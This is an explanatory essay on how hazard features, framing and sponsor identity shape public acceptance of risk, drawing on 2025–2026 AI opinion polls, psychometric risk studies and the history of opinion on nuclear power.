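# How framing and sponsor identity shape public acceptance of AI risk

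## What public acceptance, framing and sponsorship mean

Public acceptance of a technology is people's willingness to tolerate its risks, as shown by their opinions, votes or behaviour. Researchers began studying it during the disputes over nuclear power in the 1960s and 1970s, and later applied their ideas to genetically modified food and vaccines. They now apply them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Each case raises a similar puzzle because people tolerate some risks but refuse others that experts rate as smaller. Their acceptance can also depend on how the risk is described or on the name of the organisation behind it.

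Acceptability, as distinct from acceptance, concerns whether people ought to tolerate a risk, a moral question that polls cannot settle. A majority may accept an unacceptable risk, for instance because they know too little or because the harm will fall on others. They may also refuse something they would have good reason to want.

Public acceptance is hard to capture in a single percentage. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) point out that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. In the United States, for example, the share of adults who never use AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Yet half of Americans said they were worried about AI in August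 2026, including some who use it every day, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026).

Growing use of AI does not mean that people consent to its larger risks. Someone can draft emails with a chatbot without agreeing to the chance that a much stronger system will one day escape its operators' control. Giving up the chatbot would not remove that risk, whereas a shopper who distrusts genetically modified food can choose not to buy it.

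Votes are also an awkward measure, because they depend on salience, or how important people think an issue is compared with others. A voter who wants AI slowed down may still choose a candidate based on prices or immigration. There may also be no obvious candidate for that voter. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 39% of adults trusted neither major party to handle AI well. The figure comes from a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

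### Two kinds of framing

A frame is the way a speaker presents a subject. Equivalence framing gives the same facts in different words, such as lives saved or lives lost. Emphasis framing stresses one consideration about a subject over others, such as jobs over extinction.

The classic demonstration of equivalence framing comes from two psychologists, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read about the outcomes as lives saved:

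- Programme A would save 200 people. 72% chose it.
- Programme B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. 28% chose it.

Another group, of 155, read the same story with the outcomes as deaths:

- Under Programme C, 400 people would die. 22% chose it.
- Under Programme D there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. 78% chose it.

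Programmes A and C are the same, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 dead. B and D are the same gamble. All four also have the same expected number of survivors, because a third of 600 is 200. So the disease and the remedies stayed fixed while the share of people who chose the certain outcome fell from 72% to 22%. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by the starting point people use for comparison. If people start from 600 deaths, they see every survivor as a gain, and most prefer a sure gain to a gamble. If they start from no deaths, they see every death as a loss, and most will gamble to avoid a sure loss.

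A person with consistent preferences should not reverse a choice when the same outcomes are worded differently, which is why the result troubled theorists of rational choice. Responding to emphasis framing need not be inconsistent, because someone who hears about unemployment and then about extinction has heard about two different things and may have good reasons to respond differently. Most messages about frontier AI vary in emphasis, partly because there are no agreed probabilities of disaster that a speaker could restate as chances of survival. The disease problem therefore shows that wording alone can reverse a choice, but it does not measure how far a campaign could move opinion on AI.

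### Who counts as a sponsor

A sponsor is a body that develops, funds or officially backs a technology, or pays for a message about it. Several roles matter separately for trust. A developer builds the system, a funder pays for it or for advertising about it, and an endorser publicly backs it. A messenger delivers the message and may not be its sponsor. A regulator sets the rules and can refuse approval, but it is a sponsor only when it also promotes the technology.

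These roles often overlap. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of companies developing frontier models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Such a company is both the developer of the hazard and a messenger warning about it. Ortutay and Sanders also report that President Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, so the American government backs the technology while holding the power to regulate it.

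Campaign groups also sponsor opinion research. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. A separate firm did the interviewing. When a newspaper reports such a poll, readers may take the source to be the journalist, the polling firm or the campaign group, which has its own position on the issue. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it makes a finding about "trust in the source" hard to interpret without knowing which of these the respondents had in mind.

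### Opinion in late 2026

The argument over frontier AI centres on three risks: misuse by people, loss of human control over the systems, and mass job loss. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), which briefs respondents before it polls them, described misuse as bad actors using AI to take down energy grids or seize control of military weapons. It described loss of control as highly autonomous programs that humans can no longer control and that cause massive harm. It also told respondents that some of these concerns are long term or hypothetical.

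Americans worry about people using AI to cause harm, autonomous AI causing harm, and AI reducing the number of jobs. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% expect AI to mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, while 5% expect more.

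Pew also produces the most widely quoted measure of the general mood. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Of these, 9% chose more excited than concerned, 52% chose more concerned than excited, and 37% chose equally concerned and excited.

Quinnipiac's September question was much starker: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for a headline figure of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That seems right if "a risk" means a possibility worth some worry. But the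 question uses the words "could potentially", and people can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. The timing may also matter, since Quinnipiac ran the poll soon after public warnings about rogue AI agents.

The AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. CBS ran an earlier AI survey, CBS News (2026), with YouGov, whose panel members sign themselves up. If the September poll used the same method, it deserves less weight on its own. However, Quinnipiac University Poll found a similar pattern using a stronger method. Given four options, 47% of respondents said that companies should slow down, and 30% said that they should stop developing powerful systems until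 somebody can evaluate their safety.

The stronger method is probability sampling, in which the pollster picks people at random, for example from address lists or by dialling random phone numbers. Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison, citing a case in which 20% of Americans under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question.

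Random recruitment has a weakness too, because most people decline. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a response rate of 86% for the June survey among people already on the panel, but the rate is 3% when it includes everyone who refused to join or later dropped out. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education between people who answer surveys and people who don't, but it cannot fully correct for differences in outlook. The published margin of error, plus or minus 1.8 points, does not account for those differences in outlook.

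### How the questions shape the figures

Pew's 52% depends on its middle option, which more than a third of respondents chose. In March 2026 Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement in separate questions, and 80% were very or somewhat concerned while 35% were very or somewhat excited, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of respondents were both. A journalist could truthfully report either that 9% of Americans are more excited than concerned or that 35% are excited, and readers would get rather different impressions of public opinion.

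Some results differ little between polls. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose. The share who said "too quickly" was 63%, almost the same as in AP-NORC's poll. Only 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow, both well below the AP-NORC shares. The polls were seven months apart, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people who object to the pace hold a firmer opinion than those who say they are content with it.

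A wording change that looks serious can make little difference to the results. When Pew first asked its question about concern and excitement, in 2021, it used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition that mentioned recognising speech and pictures. That year 37% were more concerned than excited. In December 2022, with the current wording, 38% were.

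What people take "AI" to mean seems to matter more. In the newsletter *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the survey firm Second Raven tried to explain why a 2025 Ipsos poll had found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI products and services have "more benefits than drawbacks" when Pew had found far more concern than excitement. In October 2025, the firm asked 500 adults whether they agreed with the Ipsos statement, and an AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Among people who had thought only about effects on individuals, such as saving time, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

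That is a large gap even for a small sample, but it has at least two explanations. Thinking about society may make people more pessimistic, or pessimistic people may be more inclined to bring up society. Second Raven did not randomly assign people to either way of thinking, so its data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Its overall result was also much more positive than the Ipsos result it was trying to reproduce (50% to 20%, against 42% to 41%), so the contrast within the sample is more informative than the overall levels.

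Naming a field of use has a similar effect. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4% agreed that the use of AI in science and technology will improve ordinary people's lives, and 34.9% agreed that it will make them worse, though 69.5% also expected harmful unintended outcomes. Still, the greater agreement that lives will improve is hard to reconcile with the title of Roser's article. His five probability surveys, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, all found more negative views than positive ones, which is good evidence about AI in general but not about every use of AI that a pollster might name.

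American figures also don't carry over to the rest of the world. In June 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India are often more optimistic than people in the United States and Britain. Most of the research they reviewed comes from North America and Europe, so "the public" in this literature usually means a Western public.

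### Four rival explanations

Polls measure how much risk people say they will tolerate, but not why. Part of any explanation is the social amplification of risk, the process by which media, groups and institutions increase or reduce an event's effect on the public. Researchers disagree about what drives the underlying response, and their answers fall into four categories.

One explanation of public acceptance is that it depends mainly on the hazard, because people reject anything they see as high in dread risk (catastrophic and uncontrollable) and in unknown risk (new and poorly understood). A second is that it depends mainly on framing, so support for the same technology varies with the words and considerations people meet first. A third is that it depends mainly on trust in the sponsor, often with the added claim of a trust asymmetry, in which institutions lose trust more easily than they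 gain it. The fourth is that it depends mainly on group identity, which works through cultural cognition and party cues. Cultural cognition is the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's group. Party cues are signals of where a party or its leaders stand, which supporters use to form an opinion.

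## The view that the hazard itself decides, with nuclear power as its main case

In August 2013, 33 Americans ranked 30 hazards by risk in much the same order as a group in Oregon had in the 1970s. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, report a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two lists, where 1 would mean an identical order. For a separate ranking by benefit, the correlation was 0.91. The rankings stayed this similar despite rolling television news, the web and decades of campaigning in between. This is decent evidence that people respond mainly to what a hazard is like, and change their minds mainly when something happens, such as an accident. If opinion follows whatever people have heard lately, the small change in the order needs another explanation.

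### From behaviour to ratings

The view began in engineering. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked in the journal *Science* which risks Americans already tolerated. He studied behaviour, on the theory that a society reveals its preferences by what it tolerates. For each activity he estimated the risk as deaths per person per hour of exposure, and the benefit as the dollars people spent on the activity or the dollars it added to their incomes.

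Starr concluded that, for the same benefit, the public accepted roughly a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as living with an electricity supply. He also concluded that the accepted risk rose with about the cube of the benefit (R ∝ B³), so the public would accept about eight times the risk from a technology with twice the benefit. People who live near a nuclear power station can't easily opt out of its risks, so on Starr's account they will hold it to a much stricter standard than a ski slope.

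The weak point is the assumption that people find a risk acceptable because they have put up with it. A driver in 1960 who bought a car without seat belts may not have known the risk, or may have had no safer car to buy. An alternative was to ask people directly through psychometric surveys, which turn their judgements into numbers. In *Revealed Preferences*, a comment on Starr's work, Otway and Cohen (1975) compared this approach with analysing recorded statistics.

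The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues took the survey route in 1978, with members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber copied their procedure closely in 2013, with 75 people whom they recruited online. It runs as follows:

1. Some participants rank 30 activities and technologies by the risk of dying from them. They give the lowest a score of 10 and score the rest in proportion, so 20 means twice as risky. The other participants do the same for benefits to society.
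2. Everyone then says whether each risk is acceptable now, could be higher, or is too high, and by what factor it would have to change. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gives an acceptable level. Motor vehicles scored 50 for risk, and the people who had judged risk wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was about 6.3.
3. Everyone rates all 30 items on nine seven-point scales, which describe the character of the risk.
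4. The researchers average the ratings for each item and look for scales that rise and fall together.

The nine scales show why nuclear power became the standard example. These are the average ratings from 2013, with motor vehicles for comparison.

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Average of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 | 2.85 |
| Immediate to delayed | 4.39 | 2.23 | 3.59 |
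| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 3.59 | 2.14 | 2.99 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.47 | 2.15 | 2.40 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 | 4.32 |
| New to old | 3.73 | 5.70 | 5.33 |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 5.97 | 4.10 | 3.19 |
| Common to dreaded | 5.28 | 2.56 | 2.84 |
| Certainly not fatal to certainly fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 | 4.16 |

Of the 30 items, nuclear power was rated the least voluntary, least controllable, newest, most dreaded and most likely to kill if something went wrong.

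Many of these scales overlap. Hazards that people rate as catastrophic also tend to get high ratings for dread, and hazards that are poorly understood by the people exposed to them also tend to be poorly understood by scientists. Factor analysis, the statistical technique in the fourth step, uses this overlap to replace the nine scales with fewer, combined ones. Two combined scales, dread risk and unknown risk, captured 84% of the variation in the 2013 averages. Researchers can plot every hazard on a map with these two scales as its axes. On the 1978 map, nuclear power scored very high on both.

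Slovic's 1987 review in *Science* extended the map to 81 hazards and reported that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings stayed close to expected deaths per year. In one comparison, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 hazards, while experts ranked it 20th.

The League members may have had their facts right, since the technical definition of risk leaves out a good deal. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) point out in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that analysts usually multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. By that measure, a certain loss of one life equals a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a thousand. Someone can accept that arithmetic and still prefer the first because the second could wipe out a town, or care whether the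 victims had agreed to the risk. The greatest strength of the hazard view is that it treats public fear as a response to something real.

The 2013 results fit this account less well. In 1978 people tended to want the biggest reductions for the hazards they thought riskiest, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, neither distinguishable from zero. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, but on average participants called that level acceptable. These results are hard to interpret because the answers also imply that people wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer and smoking left roughly as it is. Such odd values could come from a small sample or a mistake in the data.

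Dread raised perceived risk, as expected, but the unknown axis had the opposite of its predicted effect, because people gave higher risk scores to hazards they considered better known. That makes some sense, since the question was about the risk of dying and everyone knows that smoking and guns kill. Still, the result makes "people fear the unknown" a shakier claim than "people fear catastrophe".

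### Accidents as signals

The map describes hazards at a single point in time. To explain why opinion changes, supporters of the view need an account of how events affect it, and they usually cite the social amplification of risk.

It starts with the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a reactor partly melted down. Kasperson and colleagues thought the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone. But the accident devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and more opposition to nuclear power. They thought it might even have made people more worried about chemical plants and genetic engineering. A calculation that counts only deaths and property damage leaves out almost all of these effects.

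Slovic explained the mismatch by an event's signal value, meaning what people infer from it about future dangers. A train crash can kill dozens of people and change few minds about trains, because passengers already understand how trains work and fail. A small reactor accident suggests that the operators may not understand their own machine and that a worse accident could follow, so it can be reasonable to react strongly even if nobody was hurt. On this account, an accident has the most signal value when the technology already rates high on the dread and unknown axes.

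Amplification then happens in two stages. In the first, information about the event passes through what Kasperson and colleagues call stations: scientists, public agencies, the news media, activist groups, friends and neighbours. Each filters the information and adds an interpretation before passing it on. In the second stage, people and institutions respond. Customers leave, house prices fall, politicians demand inquiries and insurers raise premiums. These secondary effects can set off further rounds of amplification.

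The filtering can begin before journalists hear anything. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. Amid public alarm about contaminated food and groundwater, the agency focused on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was another significant source. So from the start, the public heard about cancer risks from food and water but not from air.

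The same process can reduce public concern about a risk. Kasperson and colleagues give the examples of indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, all well-documented dangers that drew little public interest. They think an amplified response can correct a technical estimate that was too narrow, and they refuse to call it a distortion of some true level of risk.

Kasperson later used the framework to explain public reactions to low-level radiation, in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (2012). It also has some experimental support. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an earlier study in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk it conveyed grew along the way. But the framework is rather loose as an explanation, because it can account for any rise or fall in concern after an event by saying that stations amplified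 or attenuated it. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged this, calling their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and leaving open whether it would ever predict which risks people would seize on. The framework also gives considerable support to the rival views, because if journalists, agencies and campaigners decide which features of an accident people hear about, the hazard alone doesn't determine how the public reacts.

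### Liking and fearing

A more serious difficulty is that people don't seem to judge a technology's risks separately from its benefits. The more useful they think a technology is, the safer they often think it is. In reality, risk and benefit are distinct, and if anything they go together, since there is little reason to permit a dangerous technology that is also useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people base both judgements on a general good or bad feeling about the technology. Psychologists call this feeling "affect", and a heuristic is a mental short cut.

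They tested the idea in two ways. In the first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear plants. Half of them had about five seconds for each rating, on the theory that people in a hurry rely more on feeling. The correlation between students' risk and benefit ratings of the same item averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. The pattern was in the expected direction for 19 of the 23 items.

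The second experiment matters more here because it varied what people read. Students at the University of Oregon rated three technologies, including nuclear power, before and after reading a short text about either the risks or the benefits. One text described nuclear power's good safety record without mentioning its usefulness. After reading it, students lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, but they also raised their rating of the benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. Similarly, reading only about benefits lowered perceived risk.

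The effect was only a tendency. Only half of the texts moved the rating they were meant to move, and in those cases the other rating followed as predicted 45% of the time and went the opposite way 23%. Still, the finding has held up. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Texts about high benefits lowered the average rating of risk by 0.62 points, and texts about high risks lowered the average rating of benefits by 1.01. Telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that the study did not show that feeling was the cause. People might instead reason that society wouldn't rely so heavily on something dangerous.

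Someone who learns that nuclear power reduces dependence on imported oil has learned nothing about meltdowns. If that person then worries less about a meltdown, the features of the hazard can't be the whole explanation, whatever the mechanism is. But 0.62 points on a ten-point scale is a modest shift, and ratings taken a minute after reading a paragraph probably overstate the lasting effect.

Accounts of the affect heuristic tend to skip the mixed evidence on whether people see riskier technologies as less beneficial. In the Australian experiment, items that students rated as riskier on average also got lower average benefit ratings, with a correlation of −0.75 even without time pressure. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, average risk and average benefit were unrelated across the 30 items. It is hard to say how general the pattern is across technologies, because the two studies used different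 lists of items and Fox-Glassman and Weber had separate groups judge risk and benefit.

### How much the model explains

The best-known objection to the psychometric model concerns differences between people, and comes from Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics. The model's impressive figures come from averages. Averaging 75 people's ratings of nuclear power cancels out most of their disagreement, and what remains follows a regular pattern across hazards. Researchers do much worse when they try to predict what a particular person thinks. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* puts the share of variance explained at only about 20%, and calls the model's claim to explain more a "statistical illusion". The outcome that matters most for public acceptance is people's tolerance of a risk, or their demand that somebody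 reduce it, and for that the figure may be nearer 15%, according to Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*.

Sjöberg (2002), in *Are Received Risk Perception Models Alive and Well?*, criticized two newer papers for drawing optimistic conclusions despite finding the same low figures. On this reading, newness and dread are the wrong features, since a sense that a technology is unnatural better explains opposition to nuclear waste sites.

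One reply draws on *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), which reports that the classic factors explain more than critics had supposed when researchers apply them to one person at a time. The other reply is that the objection concerns a question outside the scope of the 1978 study. Fischhoff and Slovic wanted to know why people in general fear reactors more than cars, and averages are the right tool for that. Researchers need a different model to find out why two neighbours disagree about the same reactor.

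That seems a fair defence of the original study, but it narrows the hazard view a lot. The neighbours live with the same reactor, so its features can't explain why one supports it and the other doesn't. A politician who wants to know whether 40% or 60% of voters will accept a new plant is asking about those differences between people. The map also doesn't address, in either form, why support for the same technology rises and falls from year to year.

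### What accidents did to nuclear opinion

American pollsters have asked about nuclear power for half a century. The most useful series for the early accidents comes from CBS News and the *New York Times*, which asked whether people approved of building more nuclear plants. In 1977, 69% approved. In April 1979, days after the accident at Three Mile Island, 46% did. In 1986, less than a month after the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, approval was 34%. It had risen to 57% by 2008, but was 43% in March 2011, just after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan.

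Every low in support follows an accident, as the hazard view predicts, but the polls are years apart, and the accidents did not cause everything that happened between them. The sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap reviewed three decades of American polls in 1994 and found that opponents of new plants had become a clear majority in the early 1980s, after Three Mile Island but well before Chernobyl.

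Comparing separate samples also doesn't show whose views changed. Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist happened to have surveyed people in Switzerland about nuclear power five months before Fukushima, and they surveyed 790 of the same people again directly afterwards. Acceptance, trust and perceived benefits all fell, but the relationships among them hardly changed. People who had trusted the industry and the authorities more before the accident still trusted them more afterwards, and those who saw more benefits were still more accepting. In a companion paper that followed respondents for longer, Siegrist and Visschers judged the average drop to be moderate.

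A triple meltdown on live television lowered overall support for nuclear power but left people in roughly the same order, from most to least supportive. This fits the idea that events matter, but not the stronger idea that they matter more than what people already believed. It also gives trust a larger role than the psychometric map allows.

Gallup asks Americans whether they favour nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity, which is easier to agree to than building more plants. Support was 57% in early March 2011, a few days before Fukushima, and 57% again a year later. The drop that CBS News recorded had either faded within that year or depended partly on asking about new construction. Gallup's figure then fell to 44% in 2016, with no new accident to explain it, and recovered to 61% in 2025, one point below the poll's record high. Pew Research Center found a similar rise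 in support for building more plants, from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025.

Support recovered more slowly in Japan, as one would expect if nearby events affect opinion more. The *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper first found majority support for restarting the country's idle reactors in February 2023, almost twelve years after the accident.

A defender of the hazard view might explain the American swings by familiarity. Between the 1978 study and the 2013 one, nuclear power dropped from an outlier on the unknown axis to tenth out of 30, perhaps because people got used to it. However, it was still extreme on dread in 2013, and the decline from 57% to 44% came after that. Reactors also did not become more catastrophic between 2012 and 2016, or less so between 2016 and 2025.

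The better explanation is that circumstances changed. Fuel was cheap in 2016, and Gallup suggested at the time that this had weakened the case for nuclear power. Since then, energy prices, climate policy and demand for electricity have all made it look more useful. These changes are also real, and responding to them is sensible. But they are changes in the benefit of nuclear power, or in how much people hear about that benefit, and the map has no axis for either. Nuclear power can also be described in several competing ways, which makes it easier to think about only its risks or only its benefits at a given time.

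The polls therefore support a limited version of the view. Features such as catastrophic potential explain why the public has always been harder to persuade about nuclear power than about most technologies, and accidents explain some sharp falls in support, but neither explains a 17-point rise in nine years. The recovery in polls also did not undo the secondary effects that Kasperson and colleagues described. After 1979, American regulators tightened their rules and utilities cancelled orders for plants, and those decisions shaped the industry long after most voters had stopped thinking about Three Mile Island.

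### Where AI would fall on the map

"AI" is too broad to be a single point. Using a chatbot is voluntary, but loss of control over a frontier system would look very different on the nine scales. The people exposed would not have chosen it, could not avoid it by being careful, and could all be harmed at once. The danger is also new, and scientists disagree about how large it is. That is close to where nuclear power lay in 1978, in the corner where the hazard view predicts the most fear, the strongest demand for regulation, and the largest reaction to a small accident. (Whether recent AI incidents have had that effect is a separate matter.)

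This placement is an inference from the scales. A recent rating study gives some evidence, although it did not measure dread or how well people understood the risk. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people in Germany and 119 academics who work on AI to rate short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs". Each participant rated 15 of the 71 scenarios on how likely, risky and useful they were, and on whether they would be good or bad overall.

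On a scale from −100 to +100, the public rated risk at 35 on average and the academics rated it at 19. The public rated usefulness at −5 and the academics at 15. The academics also expected more of the scenarios to come true within ten years, but the public thought it more likely that AI will destroy humanity and that humans will lose control of it.

When the public judged whether a scenario was good or bad overall, usefulness counted about twice as much as risk. For the academics, it counted about three times as much. People who saw more risk in AI generally saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public but only −0.30 among the academics. This is consistent with the public relying on a general feeling about AI and the academics judging risk and usefulness more separately. It doesn't prove it, because people who are well informed about a technology with large risks and few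 benefits would produce the same pattern.

An American survey comes closer to measuring the dread axis because it separated how likely a harm was from how bad it would be. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI researchers about 18 scenarios. The voters rated the risks as both more likely and more damaging than the researchers did. Both groups considered existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, much less likely than economic or ethical harms but much more damaging. The voters stood out most in rating misuse, for example by terrorists, as more damaging than the researchers did.

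Neither expert sample is strong enough to show that the experts' lower numbers are correct and that the gap is public error. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers for a sample of 120, and Brauner and colleagues recruited experts through academic networks and published email addresses. Sjöberg's *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006) challenges the common view that the public reacts to dread while experts remain objective. AI researchers' careers also depend on the technology. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell whether voters were overestimating the danger or researchers had an incentive to play down risks of their own making. Nuclear engineers faced the same suspicion but could point to decades of operating records, and no such records exist for losing control of an AI system much more capable than today's.

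## The view that framing decides

On the framing view, the 17-point rise in American support for nuclear power between 2016 and 2025 is easy to explain. Most people have never worked out an opinion about nuclear power or most other complicated technologies, so when asked, they form one from whatever comes to mind. Whoever chooses which considerations they hear about therefore strongly influences their answer.

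There is good evidence that many people answer survey questions without a settled opinion. In a study published in 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati whether they wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion. People also often change their answers on real issues when asked again months later. In 1992 another political scientist, John Zaller, built a theory of public opinion around this instability. He argued that people hold many conflicting considerations and answer from the few they happen to remember.

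The way a question is framed can matter a lot. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault reported in 2004 that 85% of people would allow a hate group to hold a rally if the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, compared with 45% if it began with the risk of violence.

New technologies should be even easier to frame. Few people have seen the inside of a nuclear plant or know anyone who designs AI systems, so they depend on other people's descriptions. They have also rarely defended a position on the subject in front of friends, so they lose little by changing their minds. People don't have to be gullible for framing to influence them, because they have limited time to look into the subject themselves.

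### How a frame changes an attitude

Dennis Chong and James Druckman, who ran many of the main experiments on emphasis framing, set out the mechanism in a 2007 review. A consideration has to pass three tests before it affects an opinion:

1. It must be available, meaning that the person has it in memory and understands it. Someone who has never heard that reactors emit almost no carbon can't take it into account.
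2. It must be accessible, meaning that it comes to mind at the time. Recent or frequent mention helps.
3. It must be applicable, meaning that the person thinks it bears on the question. People mostly check this when they care about the subject or when they hear two sides.

A consideration that passes gets a weight. In the usual model, a person's attitude is the sum of each consideration's evaluation (v) multiplied by its weight (w), with the weights adding up to 1:

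A = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Suppose a woman rates three consequences of a proposed nuclear plant on a scale from −5 to +5. The numbers here are invented.

| Consideration | Evaluation | Weight at first | Weight after an article on climate | Weight after a second article, on accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower carbon emissions | +4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Local jobs | +2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Risk of a serious accident | −5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
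| Overall attitude | | −1.1 | +0.9 | −0.7 |

At first she is mildly opposed. After reading the article on climate she is mildly in favour, although her view of how bad an accident would be has not changed. After the second article she moves most of the way back to her original position.

Ordinary persuasion changes the evaluations. If an engineer convinced her that an accident would be less serious than she thought, and her evaluation of it rose from −5 to −3, her attitude at the original weights would rise from −1.1 to −0.1. The distinction is clear in theory, but many experiments measure a mixture of framing and persuasion, because an article that stresses the climate usually also contains facts about it.

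The model also treats the evaluations as independent, which is doubtful. In the experiments on the affect heuristic, people who read only about a technology's benefits often lowered their rating of its risks. If the climate article has the same effect, the woman's attitude will improve by more than the change in weights implies.

### Rival descriptions of the same reactors

The best historical evidence comes from sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani's 1989 study of American media coverage of nuclear power since 1945. They sorted coverage from television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns into what they called interpretive packages. A package has a central idea about what the issue is, along with the slogans, images and comparisons that people use to express it.

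In the progress package, nuclear power is a step in economic and technical development, and opponents are afraid of change. This package had almost no competition in the 1950s, when President Eisenhower was promoting "atoms for peace" as the benign alternative to the bomb. The energy independence package, in which reactors are protection against foreign suppliers, became prominent after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. In the runaway package, nuclear power is a technology that its makers started and can no longer control. In the public accountability package, the problem is companies that put profit first and answer to nobody, so a supporter could be unworried about the physics of reactors and still object to who runs them. Gamson and Modigliani also found packages in which nuclear power was a bad investment, a bargain with the devil, or the wrong path for a society that ought to use less energy.

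The strongest argument for framing comes from two nuclear accidents. In October 1966, part of the fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit, and the press took little notice. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was the biggest story in the country. Gamson and Modigliani thought the dominance of the progress package helped explain the lack of attention in 1966. By 1979, journalists had several critical packages to draw on and a movement of opponents to quote.

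The comparison is suggestive, but it can't isolate the effect of the frames because some of the difference in coverage came from the events themselves. The Fermi plant was a small experimental reactor. At Three Mile Island, officials contradicted one another for days, and the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children near the plant to leave. A Hollywood film about a reactor accident had also opened less than two weeks earlier.

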